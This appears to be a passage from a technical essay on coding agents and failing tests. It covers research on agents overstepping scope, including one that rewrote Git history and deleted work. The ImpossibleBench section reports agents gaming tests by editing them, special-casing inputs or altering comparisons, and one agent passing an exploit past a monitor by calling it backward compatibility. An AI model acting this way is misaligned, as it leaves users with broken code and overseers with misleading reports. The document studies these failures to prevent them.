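In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problems in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects, including some of the SWE-chat sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and to assign each episode to one or more categories. Human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample as real episodes.

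In 10.2% of the 16,118 episodes, an agent went beyond the request on its own initiative. Agents often changed code when they had only been asked a question about it, or added infrastructure or redesigned the program when given a narrow task. Developers took over the work more often after overreach than after any other kind of problem, perhaps because undoing the excess work is easier than describing what to undo.

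Violations of an explicit instruction were much more common, at 38.3% of episodes. In one, a developer asked for a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. This figure seems to conflict with Qu and colleagues' finding that a written declaration almost eliminated out-of-scope actions, but their tasks were short and the declaration was in the only prompt. A developer in a long session may give many instructions about style, procedure and scope. The 38.3% is also a share of complaints, not of instructions, and developers are likely to notice when an agent breaks a rule they have just stated.

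These figures don't include overreach that nobody noticed. If an agent removed the negative-days check while fixing the late fee, the developer might not find out until long after the session, when bad dates stopped appearing in the report. The true share of overreach could therefore be well above 10.2%. The developers had also agreed to make their sessions public, so they may not be typical.

Most of the recorded episodes only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. Tang and colleagues classed 8.4% as causing damage that was easy to reverse and 11 episodes (0.07%) as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent did something it had no authority to do, such as rewriting a project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work. Lasting damage was rare in good part because developers intervened. Of the problems recorded as fixed, agents fixed only 3% without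 prompting.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, and so did the share that involved overreach, while the share in which the agent broke an explicit instruction rose. Agents may be improving faster at inferring unstated limits than at obeying stated ones, though the mix of agents, models and users also changed.

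## Telling a fault in the code from an obsolete test

Even a one-token edit can be in the wrong file. The late-fee test fails with the same message whether the function is wrong (variant A) or the test is obsolete (variant B), so the agent has to find out why it fails before changing either one.

### Four causes of a failing test

A failing test has four common causes. In the table, "environment" means the machine, files, libraries and settings that the test needs.

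| Cause | How it could arise for `late_fee` | Result of rerunning the test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Variant A: a programmer wrote `< 5` instead of `<= 5` | Fails every time |
| Obsolete or mistaken test | Variant B, or a test whose author miscounted the free days | Fails every time |
| Flaky test | The test works out the days overdue from the clock, and gets 5 on some runs and 6 on others | Passes on some runs |
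| Broken environment | A library that the test loads isn't installed | Fails every time on this machine, passes on others |

The causes can be hard to tell apart, because a change of environment can expose a mistake in the test. *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2017) describes one such test, which deleted a user by an email address in capitals, although the database stored the address in lower case. The test passed on MySQL, which ignores case by default, but failed when the developers ran it on Postgres, which doesn't.

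### Steps for finding the cause

An agent can separate most of these cases in five steps:

1. Rerun the failing test several times, alone and with the rest of the suite, before editing anything.
2. Read the failure message to see whether the test reached the code it is meant to check.
3. Find the change that began the failure.
4. Compare the test with the documentation and with the message of that commit.
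5. Check whether related tests agree with the failing one.

The number of reruns needed to expose a flaky test depends on how often it fails. A test that fails at random on one run in ten has a 0.1% chance of failing three more times in a row (0.1³), so three repeated failures nearly rule out flakiness at that rate. But a test that fails on nine runs in ten has a 73% chance of failing all three reruns (0.9³). Running the test alone matters because some tests depend on state that other tests leave behind. In one case Labuschagne and colleagues examined, the developers repaired a test by resetting shared data before it ran.

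The failure message helps show whether the environment caused the failure. A missing file or library suggests that the test never reached the code. If the message reports that a function doesn't exist, somebody may have renamed or removed it. A failed comparison, as with `late_fee(5) == 0`, usually means that the test ran the code and got a different result from the one it specifies, so either the code or the test is wrong.

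To find the change that started the failure, the agent needs an earlier commit on which the test passed. It runs the test on a commit halfway between that one and the present, keeps the half in which the result changed, and repeats. The command `git bisect` automates this and needs about ten runs to search 1,000 commits. In variant B the search leads to the commit that shortened the free period, while in variant A it may lead to an unrelated edit that accidentally changed the comparison. The agent may also find that the test has never passed, for example because somebody recently wrote it to expose an old fault.

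The commit message and the documentation show whether the change in behaviour was deliberate. A message such as "shorten free period to four days", with a matching edit to the documentation, suggests that the test is obsolete, whereas "tidy fee module" suggests a fault in the code, because tidying shouldn't change a fee.

Related tests can support either diagnosis. If the commit that shortened the free period also updated a test for printed receipts to expect a fee of 10 for a five-day loan, the developer probably overlooked the failing test. But several tests that fail together may be no better evidence than one. Labuschagne and colleagues found more than one failing test in 64% of failed builds, usually with the same underlying cause.

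### How often each cause occurs

Labuschagne and colleagues studied 61 open-source Java projects that used Travis CI, a service that builds a project and runs its tests whenever a developer submits a change. They looked for single failed builds between two passing ones and reran each failed build three times. Of the 935 they could still run, 120 (12.8%) gave inconsistent results, and they classed these as flaky.

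For the other 815, the researchers inferred the cause from what developers changed to make the tests pass again. Developers changed only the code in 58.7% of cases, only the tests in 19.3%, and both in 22.0%. When developers changed both, about 30% of the changed lines were in test files, so the researchers attributed 30% of those cases to the tests and the rest to the code. The study's main result is therefore that 74.1% of the consistent failures came from faults in the program and 25.9% from wrong or obsolete tests.

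The split is approximate, because counting lines doesn't show whether the code or the test was at fault. Tests would account for 19.3% of failures if every mixed fix were due to a fault in the code, and for 41.3% if every one were due to the tests.

The study's figures also show how much an agent can learn from the change that started the failure. The last three columns give percentages of each row's total.

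| Changed just before the failure | Share of failures | Fixed in the code only | Fixed in the tests only | Fixed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 58.2% | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| Tests only | 8.3% | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Code and tests | 33.5% | 36% | 28% | 36% |

When only the code had changed, developers were about seven times as likely to repair the code alone as the tests alone. Variant B fits this case, since the developer changed the function and forgot to update the test, so an agent that relied on the rates would wrongly blame the function. The rates are a starting point, but an explicit commit message or an updated document should usually outweigh them.

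### Why the rates may not carry over to agents

The study measured failures that developers saw in the early 2010s after submitting a change. These differ from the failures that agents now receive, partly because users choose which ones to hand over. Someone who has just changed a policy may update the obvious tests and ask for help only with puzzling failures, which would make faults in the code more common among requests. Another user may find updating tests tedious and delegate that work. Agents also now write much of the code and many of the tests, and they may make different mistakes from the developers in the study.

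The method also left out failures that persisted for several builds, though a long-standing failure is a likely reason to ask for help. It excluded builds that stopped before the tests began, for example because the code didn't compile or the configuration was wrong. These made up 14.5% of all builds, compared with 18.4% in which tests failed, so we can learn little about broken environments from the 74–26 split. Such problems also become more common as a project ages. About a third of the failures that the researchers tried to rerun no longer reached the tests, usually because a library had disappeared or Travis no longer supported a feature.

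The 12.8% for flaky tests is a minimum, because a build that originally failed but passed all three reruns counted as consistent. A flaky test that fails on one run in ten would give the same result in all three reruns 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and in those cases it would not be counted as flaky.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) summarises a newer study of 500 AI-generated pull requests with test-related failures. Most of these failures occurred while the tests were running, not during compilation, and the most common kinds were failed comparisons and unexpected errors. These categories don't separate faulty code from obsolete tests, because either problem can cause both kinds of failure.

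### Predicting which tests are out of date

A project could train a classifier to predict whether the code or the test is at fault. Each training example would be a past failure, with features such as the kind of error and the files changed recently, and a label showing whether developers eventually repaired the code or the test. This needs a long record of failures with known causes, and a classifier trained on one project might do badly on another. In nine of the 28 projects that Labuschagne and colleagues compared, the average test needed maintenance more often than it found a bug.

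Some recent systems use language models for the related task of finding which tests need updating after a code change. *REACCEPT* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave a model the old and new versions of a piece of code and an existing test. The model identified whether the test was obsolete and, if so, rewrote it, using error messages from the compiler and the test run to correct its attempts. Its accuracy on both steps together was 60.2%, compared with 31.6% for an earlier trained model.

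In *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction*, Liu, Mohammadiha and Gay (2026) tested a system called MAST on 21 Java repositories at the telecommunications company Ericsson. MAST looks for affected tests by tracing which tests call the changed code, comparing the wording of code and tests, and comparing summaries written by a language model. One agent merges the results, and another removes tests with no clear connection to the change. MAST raised fewer false alarms than the researchers' earlier system, including on changes that required no test maintenance, but it missed more of the tests that needed maintenance.

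Both systems assume that the code change is correct. If a recent commit had introduced the wrong comparison in variant A, they might well recommend updating the test because it no longer matched the function. An agent could use their output as a list of tests to inspect once it has established that the change in behaviour was intended.

### What developers do with tests that stop working

Developers sometimes delete failing tests, usually because the tested feature no longer exists. *TestEvol*, by Pinto, Sinha and Orso, describes a tool for studying how test suites change and summarises their earlier study of real programs. That study found that most deleted tests had become obsolete and that developers seldom deleted tests because they were difficult to repair.

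The tool infers why a test was deleted by running it on the new program. If the test fails because a class or method it uses no longer exists, the tool classes it as obsolete. If the test fails in another way, the feature probably still exists, and developers may have deleted the test because it was too hard to repair. If the test still passes, it was probably redundant. Some of these inferences may be wrong. For example, a method can disappear because somebody renamed it, in which case a careful developer would have updated the test instead of deleting it.

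An agent can run the same check before it deletes a test. In variant B's late-fee test, only the expected fee is out of date. `late_fee` still exists, and its boundary still needs a test.

In other repairs, the expected value should not change. Pinto and colleagues give an example from PMD, a program that analyses source code. One test counted the tokens in a short piece of Java and expected nine. A change to PMD's interface broke the test, and the developers repaired it by adding one call and removing a parameter from another, but they kept the expected count of nine. An agent that responded to the error by replacing the expected count with whatever the program produced would have lost that requirement.

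Pinto and colleagues found that repairs were a relatively small share of the changes developers made to their tests, but common enough to matter. In many cases, a tool that could edit only the expected results could not have made the repair.

### Tests that break, go stale or are missing

A change to the code can make a test obsolete without making it fail. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, built a benchmark called TEBench around this problem. It has 314 tasks from ten Java projects. In each, the agent receives a project in which a commit has changed the code but not the tests, and has to bring the tests up to date. The developers' own edits serve as the answer, and they define three types of work:

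- A breaking test fails after the change, and the developers edited it.
- A stale test still passes, but the developers edited it to reflect the new behaviour.
- A missing test is one that the developers added for behaviour that the change introduced or exposed.

One task from jsoup, a library for reading web pages, contains all three. The commit changed 12 lines that control how the library indents its output. Three tests failed because they checked for the old layout. A fourth removed all line breaks before comparing results, so it passed with any layout. The developers rewrote it to check the layout directly and added a test that covers several versions of the new case.

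The late-fee suite could have a stale test in variant B as well. A test named `five_free_days` that checks only `late_fee(3) == 0` would still pass under the four-day policy, although its name describes the old one. An agent that later read the name as evidence of the policy would get the number of free days wrong.

Shang and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model. They used F1 to score which tests the agents chose to update. F1 combines precision (the share of an agent's edits that matched the developers') with recall (the share of the developers' edits that the agent found). A separate score for the quality of the updated tests combined whether they ran, whether they covered the same changed code as the developers' tests, and how similar the edits were to the developers'.

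| Type of test | Average F1 for finding it | Average score for updating it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 59.9% | 72.7% |
| Stale | 35.8% | 65.0% |
| Missing | 52.9% | 60.7% |

The seven combinations had almost the same overall F1, from 45.7% to 49.4%. Stale tests were the hardest for all of them to locate, even though updating one often takes only a small change to what it checks.

The agents' working methods explain much of this. On the jsoup task, Codex CLI ran one test file, repaired the single failure there and added a new test. It found two more failures in another package only when it ran the full suite. It repaired those and stopped, because every test passed and coverage was adequate. The stale test had not failed, and none of the seven combinations updated it.

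Agents also edited tests that didn't need it. When the developers had changed only one test, the agents changed 3.6 on average, and 13.6% of their choices were right. A simple program that listed every test directly calling the changed code found 66.1% of the affected tests, more than any agent, but only 2.0% of its list was correct. The other third depended on the change indirectly, so an agent can't find every affected test by searching for direct callers.

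These scores depend on the developers' choices, so a reasonable edit that the developers didn't make counts as a mistake. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. A more important limit for diagnosis is that the agents were told in the prompt that the code was up to date and that they must not change it. TEBench therefore measures what an agent does after being told that the tests are out of date. An agent that followed the same prompt in variant A would change the expected fee to 10 and hide the fault.

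### Repairing a test without losing its purpose

An agent that has good evidence a test is obsolete still has to repair the test without weakening it. In variant B, changing the expected fee to 10 means the test still checks the fee on day 5. Changing the line to `late_fee(5) >= 0` would also make the test pass, but the test would then accept either policy.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, studied which information helps a model make such repairs. They collected 500 cases from 15 Java projects in which a test passed on the old code, failed on the new code, and passed again after the developers edited the test. Three models received different combinations of the failure log, the changes to the code, and unchanged code that helped connect the two. The table shows the share of repaired tests that passed. Its results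 use the complete changed files, and the last row uses the amount of unchanged code that worked best for each model.

| Information given | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure log only | 17.6% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| Code changes only | 52.4% | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| Log and code changes | 60.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Log, code changes and supporting code | 62.2% | 62.6% | 69.0% |

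The code changes helped most, which is another reason for an agent to find the commit that started the failure. The log shows where the test failed but seldom why. In a case from the database Druid, a commit changed 18 methods, and the failing test called two of them directly, but neither caused the failure. The cause was in a helper class that had begun to store an original record instead of a copy. The test reached that class indirectly, through a method the commit hadn't changed, so a model that saw only the changed code would not have seen the connection.

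Showing the models similar tests from the old version of the project did not help, and DeepSeek's success rate fell from 60.8% to around 25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the similar tests were out of date in the same way, since developers often update a group of tests in one commit, and that DeepSeek copied their outdated patterns. The same problem can affect an agent that checks whether related tests agree, because if they all predate a policy change, their agreement is evidence only of the old policy.

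Giving the models the result of a failed attempt helped, especially the first time. Applying the study's findings to the coding agent Codex raised its success rate by two-thirds on cases that simple prompting had failed to solve.

A repaired test can pass without checking what it should, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the repairs with the developers' versions and look for weakened checks. A human reviewer examined a sample of about 380 and agreed with the model on 98% of them. Only about 2% of these repairs had weakened the test, though a repair that wasn't weakened could still expect the wrong result. An agent at work doesn't have the developers' repair for comparison, but it could run the repaired test on the old code. In variant B, the corrected test should fail there because the old function charged nothing on day 5, whereas a weakened check such as `late_fee(5) >= 0` would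 pass on both versions.

### How often agents edit existing tests

In real projects, agents more often add tests than revise old ones. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests in which a coding agent took part with 95,759 that showed no trace of one. The pull requests dated from January 2025 to April 2026 and came from 391 Java repositories that had both kinds. Because projects differ in how much they test, the researchers compared pull requests of the same size within each repository. In a typical repository, 55.0% of pull requests with an agent changed test code, compared with 45.8% of the others. Pooling all the pull requests hides this difference, because about 60% of each group changed test code.

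The table covers pull requests that changed both code and tests, and counts only actions on tests linked to the changed code.

| Action | No agent detected | Agent took part |
|---|---|---|
| Added a test | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| Modified a test | 26.4% | 21.7% |
| Deleted a test | 4.6% | 3.7% |

The pattern was the same for tests unconnected to the changed code and for pull requests that changed only tests. The gap in deletions was smallest for tests linked to the changed code, perhaps because anyone who removes a method must also delete its tests. Agents may be less likely to delete a test when they don't have to.

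Milanese and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Adding a test is largely self-contained, whereas changing or deleting one requires working out what it checks and whether anyone still needs it. Agents may have instructions to add tests for their own changes but none to revise old ones. Developers may also give agents tasks that call for new tests. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the first fits the TEBench results, in which agents missed most of the outdated tests that still passed.

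Pull requests with an agent added or rewrote at least one check in 23.5% of the tests they modified, compared with 19.6% for pull requests without an agent. Few modified tests lost all their checks, only 0.79% of those modified with an agent and 0.49% of the rest. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless, because a developer can move a check into a separate function that the researchers didn't count. The figures also don't capture subtler damage, such as a wrong expected value, and don't show whether an agent misdiagnosed the failure or edited the test simply to make it pass.

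Every pull request in the study had been accepted, so reviewers may already have corrected or rejected some bad edits. If the pattern holds as agents do more of the work, obsolete tests could accumulate, and later agents looking for evidence of intended behaviour would find more of them. Milanese and colleagues suggest explicitly asking agents to review the tests linked to the code they change. In variant B, asking whoever shortened the free period to do this could have prevented the failing test.

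## When passing the tests would violate the instruction

When an agent weakens a test, the patch alone seldom shows whether the agent misjudged why the test failed or took the easiest way to make it pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of this doubt. It alters tests to contradict the written task and tells agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions.

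### How passing becomes the goal

Developers who reward a model in training only for passing tests can encourage it to exploit the tests as well as to over-edit. Code that does what the task asks usually passes, so the reward mostly favours good work. But when the model can't solve a task or a test is wrong, honest work gets no reward, while an attempt that weakens the test or special-cases its input gets the full reward unless the developers' checks catch it.

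Suppose a model passes 90% of its training tasks when it works honestly, and would pass 98% if it exploited the tests whenever it got stuck (these figures are invented). Exploiting the tests earns about 9% more reward, so training gradually makes it more common. A more capable model gets stuck less often, but no honest attempt can pass a wrong test, so a training set with many wrong tests could teach even a very capable model to exploit them.

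Researchers call this reward hacking, and it predates language models. Zhong and colleagues cite a 1998 paper on a program that evolved ways of landing aircraft in a simulator. The program earned a perfect score by applying a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero.

The models in ImpossibleBench were not being trained, so passing the tests earned them no reward. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models treated passing as the way to earn one anyway. The benchmark can't show where this habit came from, but one result is consistent with it coming from training. On real projects, models exploited the tests more when they had a fuller set of tools, and the researchers suspect this is because most of the models' later training used such tools.

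### Two ways to make a task impossible

The benchmark has 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, each solved by a single function, and 349 repairs to real projects from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for each task in two ways:

- A one-off alteration changes one expected value. If the library's documentation sets a fee of 10 for a book 12 days late, the test `late_fee(12) == 10` might become `late_fee(12) == 11`.
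- A conflicting alteration keeps the original check and adds a second one that contradicts it. The suite would then require `late_fee(12)` to equal both 10 and 11.

For the real projects, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the developers' patch or with no patch. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The puzzles had no standard solutions to check against, so a few of those alterations may be faulty.

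Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with a report of the failures after each attempt. The prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found one that contradicted the task. Any pass counted as exploitation, so the ideal score was 0%. GPT-5 had these rates:

| Tasks | One-off | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Single-function puzzles | 2.9% | 1% |
| Repairs to real projects | 76% | 54% |

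Claude Opus 4.1 had a rate of 50% on the conflicting repairs and o3 had 49%, so GPT-5 was not unusual. Rates were probably lower on the puzzles because the model received the specification and tests together in one short prompt, where a contradiction is easy to see. In a large project, the agent has to find the test and work out what it implies.

GPT-5's rate is probably lower on conflicting repairs because one special case can produce a single wrong value, but no ordinary function can return two different values for the same input.

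Zhong and colleagues found that agents exploited the tests in four ways. Some edited the tests despite the ban. Others special-cased the tested input, changed how the program compares values so that a check would succeed, or made the program track earlier calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input. On the conflicting repairs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests (more than 79% of their exploits), while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. A user can notice an edited test more easily than a special case, because the test file appears in the patch's list of changed files, while the special case sits in the program code among changes that belong there.

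More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also exploited the tests more often on repairs that are easy in their original form. This suggests that agents exploit tests even when the underlying work isn't too hard for them. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the project, which takes longer to gain on a hard task.

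### Exploitation that looks like preservation

A second model can catch some of this by reading a record of the agent's work. On the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the exploits. On the real projects, Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

Opus 4, the monitor, missed an exploit that Claude Opus 4.1 justified as backward compatibility. The task was to make Django's MySQL code use the current names for two database settings instead of the deprecated ones. The altered test supplied both the old name and the new one and required the old one to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained that the program should keep supporting existing users. The monitor accepted this explanation, even though giving the deprecated name priority was the opposite of what the task asked for.

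The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Either is possible, because a fix often does have to keep old settings working. A reviewer can check a claim about compatibility by asking what people who use the old settings need. Here they needed the old name to work when it was the only one present, and a patch could have provided that while still giving the new name priority.

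### What changed the rates

The researchers tried four prompts on the puzzles with conflicting tests. All four prohibited edits to the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the next dropped the request to pass the tests. The third asked the model to point out flawed tests and told it that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them. The strictest told it to stop when it found a flawed test and not to tailor the code to it.

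GPT-5 and o3 exploited the tests in more than 85% of cases with either of the two looser prompts, so leaving out the request to pass the tests was not enough to prevent this. With the strictest prompt, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the original puzzles, where the tests were sound, the prompt did not significantly affect the models' success.

Stricter wording helped much less on real projects. The table compares it with two other changes.

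| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording | Conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | Conflicting repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording | Conflicting repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| One submission instead of several | Conflicting repairs | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | Conflicting repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
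| Option to flag the task for a human | Conflicting repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Agents flagged a task by submitting a fixed phrase, which immediately ended the run. The strict prompt had already told them to stop at a flawed test, but without this option they couldn't end the run, and each failed submission returned another report of failing tests. The option did little harm to performance on the original tasks. Similarly, in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, permission to do nothing helped agents leave already-fixed code alone.

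The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and the study doesn't establish why. Opus 4.1 exploited the tests mainly by editing them, so it may have treated the edits as corrections that didn't need human input. Users can't assume that a way to report problems will work equally well with every model.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them reduced exploitation almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Most of the few remaining passes came from code that tried to accommodate many possible tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved their success on the original tasks. Blocking edits made the biggest difference for models like Opus 4.1, but it did not prevent special-casing or other exploits in the program code.

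Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only while an agent writes code. This is a drawback for a user who wants a failing test repaired. In variant B of the late-fee example, the test is the file that needs to change, so an agent with read-only tests could not make the right edit and would have to report the problem instead. Reporting it is acceptable, but an agent that special-cased day 5 to get around the restriction would leave the library worse off than one that had edited the test.

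### Rates for newer models

ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025. Anthropic has since tested newer models on its own impossible coding problems, and *Reward Hacking* summarises the results.

| Model | No special prompt | Prompt discouraging exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Mythos Preview had lower rates than any earlier model in the comparison, but it still exploited one problem in five after a warning. These figures can't be added to the ImpossibleBench series. Zhong and colleagues noted that when Anthropic reported a similar evaluation for Opus 4.1, it did not disclose how it had built or scored the tasks. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of only 40 attempts. In a set that small, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance.

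Warnings don't always help. Anthropic also gave the models impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. The prompt against exploitation lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with that prompt (31.6%) than with a neutral one (24.0%).

Models also cheat on tasks that are possible. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup, so much that its measurements of the model's abilities became unstable. This evidence differs in kind from an ImpossibleBench score because METR was trying to measure what the model could do, not how much it cheated.

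Agents can exploit tests much less often on ordinary programming work. Yan and Kjolstad used language models to check the TensorBench runs for agents trying to pass without doing the task, for example by deleting existing tests or writing new ones that never used the requested feature. For five of the seven agents, the models flagged at most 1.5% of runs. The other two had pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7%, which Yan and Kjolstad treat as upper limits on what those agents solved. The models may have missed some cases, as the monitors in ImpossibleBench did, but the gap between 1.5% and 76% is probably too large for missed cases to explain. An agent has little reason to exploit the tests when they are sound and it can do the task.

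The habit may be part of a general tendency to bluff. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, also compared many models and found that those which cheated more as agents more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The study treats this as weak evidence of such a tendency. The correlation could have another cause, such as how hard each developer worked on fixing both problems, and it is unclear how much of the behaviour reflects an intention to deceive.

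### What the benchmark shows about ordinary requests

ImpossibleBench measures whether an agent obeys an explicit instruction when passing the tests would require breaking it. Its results are unusually clear because an agent that passes a properly altered test has broken the instruction, whatever its reasons. But a user who writes "fix the failing test" hasn't said that the specification outranks the tests or that the tests are off limits. The benchmark, like Qu and colleagues' tasks with a declared scope, therefore provides little evidence of how well agents infer such limits.

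Variant B of the late-fee example has the same structure as a one-off alteration, since one expected value contradicts the documentation. The right response in the benchmark is to stop and explain, but variant B doesn't ban editing tests, so the agent should correct the expected fee and tell the user.

In one of the benchmark's cases, an altered test in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, wrongly required a copied object to refer to a different class from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and left a comment explaining why the two classes must be the same. The researchers correctly counted this as exploitation because the prompt prohibited changes to tests. Without that prohibition, the edit would have been a reasonable correction, much like the jsoup developers' test revisions that Shang and colleagues describe.

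The scoring counts only successful exploitation, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that stops and reports the problem. It also ignores whether the agent tells the user what it did. If an agent edits a test and admits it, it has still broken an instruction, but the user can restore the test in a minute. If the agent reports only that all the tests pass, the user may not discover the edit until the program fails.

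The published exploitation rates could be higher or lower than those in everyday work. Few real test suites contain a deliberate contradiction, which suggests that exploitation is rarer in practice. But the headline figures for GPT-5 come from prompts refined to discourage exploitation, and most users don't write such prompts. When a real test is wrong, an agent without such instructions may be more likely to write code to fit the test than the benchmark suggests.

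### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules below come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern other subjects, such as teenage users. One exception is a section added in August 2026, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which may apply to how a model reports a task it can't complete.

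OpenAI asks models to consider the intent and context of a request as well as its wording. One of its examples is a user who pastes in "a piece of code and test failures (hoping for a fix)" without any instructions. The model should try to work out what the user wants. If that is unclear, it should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should not pursue goals that the user hasn't stated and that don't follow from the instructions.

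Another of OpenAI's examples is close to a preservation constraint. A developer asks for type annotations (labels for the kind of data each variable holds) on a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search from 0, so it gives the wrong answer when every number is positive. The model should add the annotations and leave the apparent bug alone. If a person is reading the reply, the model should also mention the bug. If another program will use the output and the developer has asked for code only, the model should return only the code.

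OpenAI's general rules also cover a test that no legitimate patch can pass, though applying them takes some interpretation. A model that can't fulfil an instruction should make that clear. If it can't finish a task within the agreed scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider scope, even when exceeding the scope without asking seems to be in the user's interest. Under this rule, an agent that has promised not to change the tests should report a wrong test instead of correcting it, however certain it is that the test is wrong.

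The rules on honesty apply to what the agent reports afterwards. By default, it should not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and it should be open about any action that a reasonable user might find surprising. An agent that special-cases an input and then reports only that the tests pass would violate these rules, because its report is true but leads the user to believe that the function works. If an agent has broken the rules, it should stop at once and tell a person.

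Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its general-access models and uses it in training them. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority and illustrates many of them with examples of good and bad replies. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its intentions and the reasons behind them, which it expects to make good values more likely. When an agent faces a bad test, a specific rule is easier to check, but a reason can extend to a case that nobody wrote a rule for.

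OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic writes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. A user who wants the tests left intact should therefore say so in the request, check whether any test files were changed, and read the program code for conditions that match a test's exact input.

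## Choosing between editing the code, editing the test and asking

When a user has said nothing about the tests, an agent facing a failing test can edit the code, edit the test or ask. The documentation and the project's history often favour one option without showing conclusively that it is right, so the agent has to decide how much confidence is enough. A simple method from decision theory is to estimate how bad each mistake would be and choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

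### A three-way rule

Let *p* be the probability that the test is obsolete, once the agent has ruled out a flaky test and a broken environment. The code is then at fault with probability 1 − *p* (the rule ignores cases where both need changing). Suppose that wrongly editing the test costs 10, wrongly editing the code costs 4, asking costs 1 and the right edit costs nothing. These losses are invented for illustration. The expected losses are:

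- 10 × (1 − *p*) for editing the test
- 4 × *p* for editing the code
- 1 for asking

Editing the test is best if *p* is above 0.9, and editing the code is best if *p* is below 0.25. In between, the agent should ask. An agent that couldn't ask would switch from editing the code to editing the test at 10/14, or about 0.71.

A reasonable starting value for *p* is 0.26, the share of consistent failures that Labuschagne and colleagues attributed to the tests. This gives starting odds of 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The agent then updates the odds with Bayes' rule, multiplying them by the strength of the evidence. Evidence favours an obsolete test "5 to 1" if the agent is five times as likely to find it when the test is obsolete as when the code is wrong.

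| Evidence | *p* | Loss: edit the test | Loss: edit the code | Loss: ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.26 | 7.40 | 1.04 | 1 | Ask, narrowly |
| 5 to 1 for an obsolete test | 0.64 | 3.63 | 2.55 | 1 | Ask |
| 40 to 1 for an obsolete test | 0.93 | 0.66 | 3.73 | 1 | Edit the test |
| 5 to 1 for faulty code | 0.07 | 9.34 | 0.26 | 1 | Edit the code |

In the second row, editing the test is the worst of the three options, even though the test is more likely than not to be obsolete. Starting from 0.26, the agent needs evidence of about 26 to 1 before it edits the test, but it can edit the code on almost any evidence of a fault there.

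In variant B of the late-fee example, a commit message announcing a four-day free period might be worth 40 to 1 alone, since it shows that the change was deliberate. Suppose instead that the message is only "update fee rules", worth 8 to 1, and the same commit changes the documentation, worth 5 to 1. If these clues were independent, multiplying them would also give 40 to 1. But a developer who changes the rules on purpose usually updates the documentation too, so the second clue adds less once the agent has seen the first. If it adds only 2 to 1, the total is 16 to 1, *p* is 0.85 and the agent should ask.

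### How the losses change the answer

In general, the agent should edit the code if *p* is below (loss from asking ÷ loss from a wrong code edit), and edit the test if *p* is above 1 − (loss from asking ÷ loss from a wrong test edit). The table applies these thresholds to the three values of *p* derived from the evidence.

| Wrong test edit | Wrong code edit | Asking | *p* = 0.07 | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.93 |
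|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | Code | Ask | Test |
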